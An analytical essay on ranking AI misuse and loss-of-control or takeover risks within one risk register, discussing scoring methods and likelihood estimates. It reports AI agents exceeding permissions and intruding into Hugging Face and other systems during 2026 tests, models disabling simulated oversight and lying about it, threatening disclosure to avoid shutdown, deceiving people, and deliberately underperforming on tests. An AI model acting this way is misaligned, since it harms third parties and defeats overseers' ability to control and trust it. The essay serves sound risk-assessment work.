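# Comparing loss-of-control and misuse harms in a single AI risk register

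## Two kinds of AI harm and the register that lists them

A risk register lists things that could go wrong for an organisation. Each entry includes estimates of how likely and how bad the event would be, the name of the person responsible for it, and a plan. Banks, hospitals and government agencies keep risk registers. For the companies that build the most capable AI models, and the officials who supervise those companies, two unusual risks could rank at the top. One is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm, for example to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Its extreme form is an AI takeover. It is hard to decide whether a takeover should rank above or below a biological attack, partly because experts disagree about the odds and partly because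 the two harms are not measured in the same units.

### What a register holds and what hangs on it

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a template for a cybersecurity risk register in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025). Each row, or entry, is one risk. The columns hold an identifier, a priority, a description, a category, a likelihood, an impact, a rating that combines likelihood with impact, the planned response and its cost, an owner and a status. The description should be a scenario with a threat source, an event, a weakness that allows the event and the resulting damage. In NIST's example, a construction crew cuts a fibre-optic cable that was not in a conduit, so a data centre loses its connection and the financial systems go down.

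The register needs to state whether each likelihood and impact score describes inherent, current or residual risk. Inherent risk is the risk before the organisation has done anything about it, current risk takes account of the measures already in place, and residual risk is what remains after the planned response. If a developer scores biological misuse before safeguards and AI takeover after them, the two scores are not comparable.

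Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, a companion to the NIST report, note that a similar template would work for any type of risk. In the process they describe, senior leaders set priorities, budgets and the amount of risk they will accept. Staff below them fill in the rows, and the merged list goes back to the leaders to rank.

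AI requires one change to NIST's risk register, in the impact column. That column covers damage to the enterprise and its objectives, but an epidemic that someone started with a chatbot's help would mostly kill people who had never dealt with the chatbot's maker. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that general management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while safety standards define it as the probability and severity of harm to people. They give the safety definition priority for frontier AI, and a register of the gravest AI risks makes little sense under the management definition.

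Several decisions depend on the result. If a model's risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses it again; if it is still too high, the developer holds the model back or recalls it. The ranking also affects which safeguards engineers build first, which research gets funded, which tests regulators demand, and where they send the few inspectors who understand the subject. Yet Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge each risk on its own and combine the risks only implicitly or not at all. They write that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The vagueness matters little while every risk passes its own test, but a developer needs to compare risks when deciding whether the same engineers should spend the next quarter on filters for biology questions or on monitoring AI agents.

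### Who does the harm

In misuse, a person uses an AI model to cause harm, and the model does what they ask. For example, a man with some laboratory training and a grudge could use a chatbot to get past the steps he had failed at, grow a pathogen and release it in a railway station.

Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose a company puts AI agents in charge of its cloud servers and gives them a badly specified goal. To reach it, they copy themselves to machines outside the company and keep running after the engineers order a shutdown. Finding all the copies takes a year and a ruinous sum of money. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so a chatbot that produces threats until someone restarts it does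 not qualify.

In an AI takeover, AI systems hold decisive power and people cannot get it back. For example, AI systems that run most of the world's power grids, factories and weapons might stop carrying out orders that conflict with their own goals. Parliaments would still meet, but their decisions would have no effect, and nobody could change that.

Sources use "takeover" and "loss of control" differently. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines takeover narrowly, as misaligned AI systems (systems that go egregiously against their developer's intentions) seizing effectively all power by means other than deals with people that the systems largely honour. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses "takeover" for a sudden seizure and treats separately a gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces human labour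 until people lose their autonomy. For ranking purposes, the end state matters more than the speed, so a gradual process that leaves AI systems permanently in charge is also a takeover. NAVER, the South Korean internet company, sorts the AI harms that worry people into two groups, misuse and loss of control, but defines loss of control as the severe disempowerment of the human species. That definition describes takeover and leaves no row for the runaway agents on the cloud servers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks NAVER down partly because it does not subdivide loss of control.

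An existential outcome is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, regardless of who caused it. Chin counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. A pandemic designed by a terrorist could in principle be existential, while an AI takeover almost always would be, even if everyone survived it.

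An epidemic may be equally bad for its victims whether a person or an AI system released the pathogen, but preventing it requires different defences in each case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates misuse from misalignment according to which actor has bad intent. To keep dangerous capabilities from a bad user, the developer tries to train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious requests, restrict some abilities to vetted customers and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. This approach assumes that the model itself isn't working against the developer. If it is, vetting customers doesn't help. The developer then needs better ways to check the model's work, training that holds up in unfamiliar situations and, if those fail, the precautions a firm takes against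 an untrustworthy employee, such as limited permissions and close monitoring.

Some measures, such as monitoring, help with both loss of control and misuse, though the signs to look for differ. Others may reduce one risk while increasing the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI systems with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. The worry is that a system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do something terrible. They do not think the conflict is inevitable, and they favour robustness, good governance and control methods that limit what a system can do. But if they are right about current techniques, spending money to reduce the risk of takeover can raise the risk of misuse, and a register with one "planned response" field per risk has no obvious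 place to record that.

### Why the two resist comparison

Misuse has precedents, so an analyst can begin with the rate of past attacks and ask how much AI raises it. Chin pairs the biological entry with the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others, and the cyber entry with Stuxnet, the computer worm that reportedly wrecked 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Modern AI had no part in the anthrax attack and probably none in Stuxnet, but Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups now use AI tools in real cyber operations. For sudden takeover, Chin's nearest precedent is the 1973 Chilean coup, which people carried out without AI, and the paper's pathway comes from a work of fiction. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated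 oversight and then made false statements about it. Such behavior may be a precursor to takeover, but it gives no base rate for one, and experts who have seen the same evidence range from calling loss of control implausible to taking extinction seriously.

This contrast is easy to overstate, because there are no data on the most extreme misuse either. The anthrax letters killed five people, which is thin evidence about an epidemic that kills ten million, and the attacker had sophisticated equipment and the skill to use it. The difference still affects which risks people notice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that current pressure is greatest from misuse and crime, false information and threats to critical systems, and it lists catastrophic and existential risks because of how severe they could be. People who sort risks by present harm can therefore write a different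 register from the same survey than people who sort by possible severity.

Loss-of-control and misuse harms are also hard to measure in the same units. Analysts usually count the harm of a biological attack in deaths and that of a cyber attack in money. Agencies can convert between the two using the value of a statistical life, a standard but disputed measure of the sum an agency treats as equal to preventing one expected death. Deaths from an AI seizing power, according to Redwood Research, "could be the majority of people and could also be almost no one". Redwood guesses in the same notes that, averaged over the possible outcomes, about half of the people alive at the time of a takeover would die, with about a 25% chance of extinction, and describes these numbers as very speculative. These estimates still leave a large share of cases in which billions of people survive but lose any say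 in their future. A register that measured harm only in deaths would record that loss as zero. Ziosi and colleagues observe that economic damage, physical injury, the erosion of trust and violations of rights "may seem incommensurable", and permanent disempowerment is even harder to put on a common scale.

Even when a register counts only deaths, the size of the worst outcomes makes harms hard to rank. These outcomes could kill everyone alive, about eight billion people, and the loss is larger still for those who also count future generations. An epidemic that would kill ten million people and has a one in a hundred chance of happening has an expected toll of 100,000 deaths. A takeover that would kill everyone has the same expected toll if its probability is one in 80,000, and ten times that toll if its probability is one in 8,000. No one has evidence that could distinguish between those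 two probabilities, so the ranking can depend on a number nobody knows. An engineered pandemic has some of this long tail too, but most misuse entries describe much smaller attacks.

Loss-of-control and misuse harms share causes, so their rows in the register are not independent. The skill that lets a criminal's AI agent break into a hospital network could also help a rogue system resist shutdown; Bengio and colleagues include offensive capabilities among the things an uncontrolled system would need to persist. In Chin's pathway for sudden takeover, the AI system causes human extinction with biological weapons and drones. A person may also set an AI system loose, out of malice or a belief that it deserves freedom, and Shah and colleagues raise the case of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help steal its own weights. Because of these overlaps, someone using the register could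 count the same death twice, and a single safeguard is worth more than any one row shows.

### Four methods, and a test for them

There are four main ways to handle such entries, three of which rank them on a single list. Expected fatalities multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by the number of deaths it would cause, and ranks entries by the total. A multi-attribute score rates each entry on several kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial losses and rights violations, and adds up the weighted ratings. Lexical priority ranks existential outcomes above all others, so that no amount of lesser harm can outweigh them. Parallel registers keep misuse and loss of control on separate lists, each with its own scale and limits.

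Any of these can distort an organisation's priorities. A ranking is distorted if changing an arbitrary feature of the scale would change it, or if it leads the organisation to put effort where, by its own beliefs, that effort would prevent less harm than it would elsewhere.

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that places each risk in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, and turn the bands into scores. A study of 30 papers on such grids, summarised by SPE (the Society of Petroleum Engineers), found that the ranking can reverse with the scoring convention. In an invented example with five-point scales, a rare and extreme risk scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, while a more ordinary one scores 2 and 3. The products are 5 and 6, so the ordinary risk ranks as worse. If the same bands are numbered the other way, so that 1 is worst, the extreme risk scores 5 and 1 and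 the ordinary one 4 and 3. The products are then 5 and 12, and because low numbers now mean bad risks, the extreme risk ranks as worse, although the likelihood and severity assigned to each risk are the same as before.

A sensible list can still lead to misdirected effort. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) compares two common rules for spending a safety budget. One is to choose the set of measures that reduces risk the most, and the other is to rank the measures and work down from the top until the money runs out. When the measures have uncertain but correlated effects, as they often do, the two rules can lead to different choices. Overlap between measures is a simpler cause of the same problem. Suppose a developer can afford two of three measures. On its own, a filter on biology questions would prevent 60 expected deaths, human review of suspicious accounts 50, and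 tighter limits on AI agents 40. But the filter and the reviewers would mostly catch the same people, so adding the reviewers to the filter would prevent only 10 more deaths. Working down the list would therefore prevent 70 expected deaths, while combining the filter with the limits on agents would prevent 100.

Neither half of the definition depends on whether the organisation's beliefs are true. A developer that thinks takeover almost impossible, and spends accordingly, may be badly mistaken, but its ranking has not distorted anything. Some choices about a scale are arbitrary, such as whether the worst band is numbered 1 or 5. But how heavily to weigh the loss of self-government against the loss of life is a moral judgement, and a ranking ought to change when that judgement does.

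## Writing entries that can be compared

Two people writing entries for a register may differ over what an entry covers, and this can change the order of the register before anyone has chosen a severity scale. The three entries in this table and their numbers are invented, and the numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Invented entry | Scenario | Chance per year | Harm if it happens |
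|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Criminals use AI agents to shut down a large hospital supplier's computers, delaying care across a country | 30% | 20 deaths and $8 billion in losses |
| Biological misuse | A small group uses an AI model's help to make and release a contagious pathogen | 0.25% | 2 million deaths |
| AI takeover | AI systems gain decisive power and people cannot get it back | 0.1% | In a quarter of cases all 8 billion people die; in the rest nobody dies, but human control ends for good |

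All three entries cover the whole AI industry for one year. They account for the safeguards that developers and governments already have, and count only harm that would not have happened without AI. On these terms, a biological attack is two and a half times as likely as a takeover. The harms are harder to compare, but comparing the likelihoods is enough to show what goes wrong when entries do not match.

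### What has to match

Writing an entry starts with defining the scenario. Chin breaks a risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, these are a model with the relevant capabilities, the release of an agent, and mass injury and death. An entry that specifies all three is hard to broaden or narrow by accident. Suppose instead that an analyst who knows a lot of biology splits the biological risk into five entries, one per family of pathogen, at 0.05% a year each, while takeover stays a single entry at 0.1%. Takeover now ranks above every biological entry, although no one's estimate of either risk has changed. The split may be useful for planning, but takeover should be compared with the total biological risk, which is about 0.25% a year.

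Chin also prefers the term "risk modeling" to cybersecurity's "threat modeling", because a threat implies an attacker and some AI risks have none. The NIST scenario format begins with a threat source and needs the same adjustment, because in a takeover the source is the AI system itself.

The endpoint is the moment when the analyst counts the risk as having happened. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, separates harm that occurred from capabilities that have only been demonstrated. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, and the data loss was real. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but there was no documented harm to a customer. Mixing the two endpoints in one register means comparing attempts with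 disasters. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that some group seriously attempts the biological attack, and one attempt in twenty succeeds. An entry that ends at the attempt shows 5%, and one that ends at 2 million deaths shows 0.25%. The figure for takeover depends even more on the endpoint. If its entry ended when an AI system broke into outside computers without permission, the figure for 2026 would be 100%, and takeover would rank above cyber misuse.

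Mismatched time periods have a similar effect. If an event has the same chance *p* every year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 0.1% annual chance of takeover becomes about 1% over ten years, which makes takeover look four times as likely as biological misuse if the figure for biological misuse covers only one year. The ten-year figure for cyber misuse is 97%, which doesn't show that a country should expect about three such attacks in a decade, whereas a takeover can happen only once. Whoever runs the register therefore has to choose between the chance of at least one event and the expected number of events. They also need a rule for harm that arrives late, since a pathogen released in December would kill most of its victims the following year. In the invented entries, the event must begin within the year, but later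 deaths still count.

Criminals attacked hospital computers before they had AI agents, so a register of AI risks needs a baseline estimate of how much harm would happen without AI. If the biological entry's 0.25% is the total chance of an attack, and 0.2% would remain without AI, then AI adds 0.05 percentage points. An AI takeover has no such baseline, so its entire 0.1% is due to AI, which is twice what AI adds to the biological risk. OpenAI applies a rough version of the baseline rule. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The novelty test excludes old dangers, but it is pass or fail, so it doesn't provide the size of the increase needed to rank risks.

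Developers tend to consider the risk from their own models, while regulators tend to consider the risk from everyone's. Suppose ten developers contribute equally to both risks, and one compares its own share of biological misuse, 0.025%, with the whole industry's chance of takeover, 0.1%. Takeover then looks four times as likely, although the industry's chance of biological misuse is 0.25%. A developer's safeguards may also prevent less misuse than its share of the risk suggests, because a person whom one model refuses can try another. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match its own models' ability to find and exploit security weaknesses.

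Finally, both entries have to count the same safeguards. Suppose existing measures cut the biological risk from 1.25% to 0.25% and the takeover risk from 0.3% to 0.1%. Biological misuse is more likely than takeover both before and after those measures. But if the biology team reports its figure after safeguards and the takeover team reports its figure before them, takeover will look more likely, at 0.3% against 0.25%. It also matters where the safeguards operate. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure during a hacking exercise, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. A score that assumes the product's safeguards is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the same model in the company's laboratory.

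### When one capability feeds two entries

Even well-matched entries can overlap. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks cybersecurity as one of three capabilities that could lead to severe harm, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate risk tiers for cyber offence and loss of control. A model that becomes much better at hacking without human help could move up a tier in both categories. This is reasonable because an attack by criminals and an escape by a rogue system are different events.

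Some events fit two entries, so adding the entries' probabilities counts those events twice. For example, a criminal might launch an AI agent against one hospital, and the agent might then spread to fifty others and ignore his instructions to stop. Suppose the register gains a fourth entry, with a 10% chance per year, for damaging intrusions by AI systems that nobody can control at the time. If four of those ten percentage points are cases that a criminal started, the 30% for cyber misuse already includes them. Adding the two entries gives 40%, but the chance of an intrusion of either kind is 36%, assuming at most one a year.

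A fixed order of precedence removes the double count. For example, any event that leaves AI systems with decisive power goes under takeover, whoever started it and whatever weapons the systems used. Of the remaining events, those in which a person intended harm go under misuse, and the rest go under loss of control short of takeover. Under this rule the runaway hospital attack is misuse, and the fourth entry falls to 6%. Another order would give different totals for each entry, so scorers need to know which order applies.

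Each harm should count once, but a capability such as autonomous hacking should appear in every entry that depends on it, so that the benefit of a better defence against hacking is counted in all of them.

### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, after a misconfiguration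 left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case. Meta and Google had incidents too, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught agents trying to deceive real people while it was testing Anthropic and OpenAI models.

At first, neither of two groups at OpenAI dealt with the whole problem. By OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the company opened a security incident. A security team treated the outage as a security fault, while others had the evidence that the models were misbehaving. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. They closed the security holes they knew of and let testing resume, and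 within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI has since made clearer rules about which teams must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. The equivalent in a register is to give each entry one named owner, who must consult the owners of entries that share its capabilities.

The incidents are also hard to classify. The damage was a cyber intrusion, but OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". They could count as misuse or as loss of control, depending on whether one sorts by actor, cause or outcome.

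Sorting by actor means asking who intended the harm, as Shah and colleagues do when they separate misuse from misalignment. These events were not misuse, because the testers had told the models to hack only as part of an exercise, and nobody wanted an attack on Hugging Face. Loss of control also fits poorly if, as Bengio and colleagues propose, the term requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, since AISI ended all its runs within an hour of raising the alert. None of the three invented entries covers these events, so a working register would need the fourth, for AI systems that act outside their permission but that people can still stop. "Sandbox escape" would be the wrong name for that entry, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and its *Incident Report* stresses that they did not escape anything.

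Standard reporting forms are of little help here. As Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), security reports assume that a malicious attacker exploits a weakness and that the system's operator is the victim, whereas safety work aims to protect outsiders from the AI system. The Hugging Face intrusion fits partly under each. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* lists OpenAI as both a developer and deployer of the system and one of the parties it harmed.

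Classification by cause is less stable. In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been working under a false description of their surroundings. By September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, it had instead attributed them to two kinds of misalignment: the models read evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. The damage from the original three incidents had not changed, but a register sorted by cause would have had to move them from one list to another.

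OpenAI blamed both misaligned models and missing safeguards. Outsiders argued over which mattered more. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions experts who suspected a botched test environment, and replies that attempts to play down the role of a misaligned AI miss the point. There may be no single answer. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), the chance that an agent gets out of bounds on a given attempt is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something outside its permission and *b* is the chance that its surroundings let the action succeed. If *a* is 10% and *b* is 50%, the result is 5%, and halving either one reduces it to 2.5%.

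Bouke audited 22 incidents, including two experiments designed to keep their effects inside the test environment. In the other 20, the surroundings did not block the action. The agents' behaviour also mattered. Thirteen of the 22 reports describe agents that kept going when they should have stopped or asked for help, while Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. Published reports rarely mention failed attempts, so nobody can calculate *a* and *b* from them. "Bad test environment" and "misaligned model" are poor names for rival categories, since most of these events needed some degree of both problems.

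Sorting by outcome puts the intrusions beside attacks by criminals. OpenAI (2026) did this in its first statement, on 21 July, when it called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". This has some merit, because a hacked company faces much the same repairs whoever hacked it, and defences can carry over. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But the misuse owner's other tools, such as vetting customers, would not have helped, because no customer was involved.

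Outcome labels can also vary more than expected. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news and uses AI to label them; the labels are not the OECD's official views. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records economic and reputational harm. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), which covers the test failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together, records harm to human or fundamental rights.

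Intent should decide which entry an event belongs to, because it largely determines which defences apply and is less likely than a diagnosis of causes to change during the investigation. Outcome should determine the severity score. Causes can have their own field, with room for more than one. However, intent may be unknown at first. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July, so an analyst would have had to mark the entry as provisional in the meantime.

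A yearly rate also depends on how incidents are counted, and databases count them differently. The OECD monitor has an entry for the Hugging Face intrusion dated 21 July, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), and four more dated within the following week: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears*, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*. A sixth, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security*, combines the intrusion with incidents at other companies. The AI Incident Database lists 12 reports of the intrusion under one incident number. It groups a new case with an earlier one if the causes, harms and AI system are the same.

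AISI faced the same choice within a single evaluation. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, but wrote that the 19 "were not separate incidents", since most came from one sustained effort by one agent. An analyst could record this as one event, 10 or 19. The invented cyber entry treats a whole attack, with all its damage, as one event, so a comparable rate should include AISI's evaluation as one event.

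## Estimating likelihood when one risk has data and the other does not

The invented register gives cyber misuse a 30% chance per year, biological misuse 0.25% and AI takeover 0.1%. In a real register, an analyst could check the cyber figure against thousands of incident reports and the biological figure against a short list of past attacks, but the takeover figure would have to come from laboratory tests, arguments and expert opinion. Listing the three figures in one column makes them look equally well supported.

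### Cyber misuse

Data on AI-assisted crime are plentiful, but they rarely measure what a register entry needs. The OECD's monitor recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Those totals mix cyber attacks with deepfake fraud and disputes over automated decisions. They also come from news reports, so they grow when journalists write more about AI.

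Financial losses are closer to the harm in the entry. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure, but that total includes crimes that didn't involve AI. One way to estimate AI's contribution is to compare forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts forecast in May and June 2026 that losses reported to the FBI in 2031 would be $46 billion if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. The $24 billion difference is the forecast effect of faster progress. AI's total contribution would be larger, since criminals would also use AI if progress were slow.

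Tests on simulated networks measure a model's ability to carry out attacks, not how often attacks will happen. Models with explicit instructions and network access have carried out multi-step attacks on their own on networks with no active defenders. To turn these results into a yearly probability, an analyst also needs to know how many criminals will try and how well the real targets defend themselves. Suppose 50 groups a year try to shut down a large hospital supplier, and each has a 1 in 140 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/140)^50, or 30%. If a new model doubles each group's chance, the chance of at least one success rises to 51%. The number of groups is uncertain, but police and security firms can at least estimate it.

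### Biological misuse

The record of biological attacks is short. According to Williams, no non-state group is suspected of killing 1,000 people with a biological weapon, and Japan was the only state to do so in the 20th century, in its attacks on China during the Second World War. Some writers blame the siege of Caffa in 1346 for bringing the Black Death to Europe, but according to several sources it probably mattered little.

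An attack that has never happened may still be possible. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack were 0.25%, there would be a 78% chance of a century without one. At 1% a year, that chance would be 37%, and at 5% it would be less than 1%. A century without an attack is therefore good evidence against a yearly chance of 5%, but it does little to distinguish 0.25% from 0.01%. The count also depends on what qualifies as an attack. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams describes forecasters who disagreed over whether to include attempted or suspected attacks. Most counted only confirmed ones, which gave them a base rate of zero for most of the questions.

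Since those attacks happened without modern AI, an analyst also has to estimate how much AI helps. In an uplift trial, researchers give an AI model to some participants but not others and compare the results. Anthropic ran one to measure how much Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, would help someone acquire a biological weapon and plan its use. The company set its danger threshold at five times the control group's score. *AI and biological risk*, a forum post, relays an objection from the research group Epoch AI: the control group scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, which makes sense only if the scale runs past 100%. It was also unclear where the threshold had come from.

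Even a well-run trial doesn't give a yearly probability without further estimates. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* bases these on historical cases, expert judgement and rates for similar events. It considers a scenario in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also lets them draw up worrying attack plans. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

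*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reaches similar numbers from a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters, who were asked about human-caused epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people. The median specialist put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. A register that counts only the risk AI adds would enter the 1.2-percentage-point difference, and only if the analyst thinks models have those abilities. The rough agreement between the two studies is weaker support for the numbers than it appears, because both rely on expert judgement where historical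 data are missing.

### Takeover

Behavioural tests provide evidence about the early steps of a takeover. In tests set in fictional companies, models from several developers threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid being replaced or shut down. In other tests that the World Internet Conference cites, models exceeded their permissions or ignored instructions to stop. In the 2026 intrusions, AI systems acted outside their permissions in the real world. But nobody has observed the later steps, so these cases give no base rate for takeover.

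A clean test result is also hard to interpret. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that tests set a lower bound on what a model can do, and that a capable model may deliberately underperform. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligent AI at the present level of understanding, but their point about testing does not depend on that view. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model would resist shutdown in some circumstances, and its tests catch 80% of such models without false alarms. After a clean result, the chance is about 5%. If the model can recognise a test and the catch rate falls to 40%, the chance after a clean result is about 13%.

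Conceptual arguments are meant to cover the steps that tests cannot reach. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the problem into a chain of conditional probabilities, which Hadshar sets out in a summary of AI forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and act on their plans, and an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than versions that look attractive but would seek power in unintended ways, and a 65% chance that some deployed systems would seek power with a high impact, for example by causing more than $1 trillion in damage. The product is about 14%. His estimate for existential catastrophe was 5%, which implies that he thought high-impact power-seeking would lead to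 one in a little over a third of cases.

A chain like this lets a critic object to one estimate at a time, and small changes to several estimates can change the result a lot. Someone who reduces each of the first four by a fifth gets 5.5% instead of 14%, without disagreeing strongly with Carlsmith about any of them.

Some arguments about AI catastrophe concern extinction and have little to do with takeover. Hadshar lists the arguments that forecasters exchanged in 2022. Sceptics said that killing everyone would be a huge logistical problem, and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that AI systems might act early to prevent their own shutdown and might need to succeed only once. The sceptics' points about remote populations are a good reason to doubt extinction, but AI systems could hold decisive power without killing those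 people.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to settle such questions by forecasting was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters from June to October 2022. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a later study by the same institute, defines superforecasters as people who finished in the top 2% in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament or did very well on a public forecasting site.

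Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, about 800 million people today, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The table gives median forecasts.

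| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens cause a catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens cause extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The biological numbers deserve less weight. Teams debated smaller biological events, such as laboratory leaks and a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity. But the organisers worried that written discussion of the worst pandemics might give someone ideas for causing one, so they asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, and did not ask for written reasons. Only seven biology experts answered the second survey, and they do not represent the field, because the organisers recruited partly among people who study existential risk.

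Superforecasters' and experts' estimates differed by a factor of up to 100, but both groups rated AI likelier than engineered pathogens to cause each outcome. A developer can therefore rank the two by how likely they are to kill hundreds of millions of people without deciding which group to believe. That ranking doesn't apply to the invented biological entry, whose 2 million deaths are far below the threshold. It is also an imperfect guide to takeover risk, because the questions were about whether AI would cause mass death, which excludes a takeover that kills no one and might include a massacre by people using AI.

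The two rows may also overlap. Williams noticed that the biology experts' overall estimates were much higher than the superforecasters', although the two groups' forecasts for laboratory leaks and attacks were fairly similar. One possible explanation is that some experts were thinking of an AI system that releases a pathogen itself. By the order of precedence described earlier, such an event belongs under takeover if it leaves AI systems in charge.

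Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the original hope that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to good shared predictions. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. Both groups have features that could bias their forecasts. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers pointed out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

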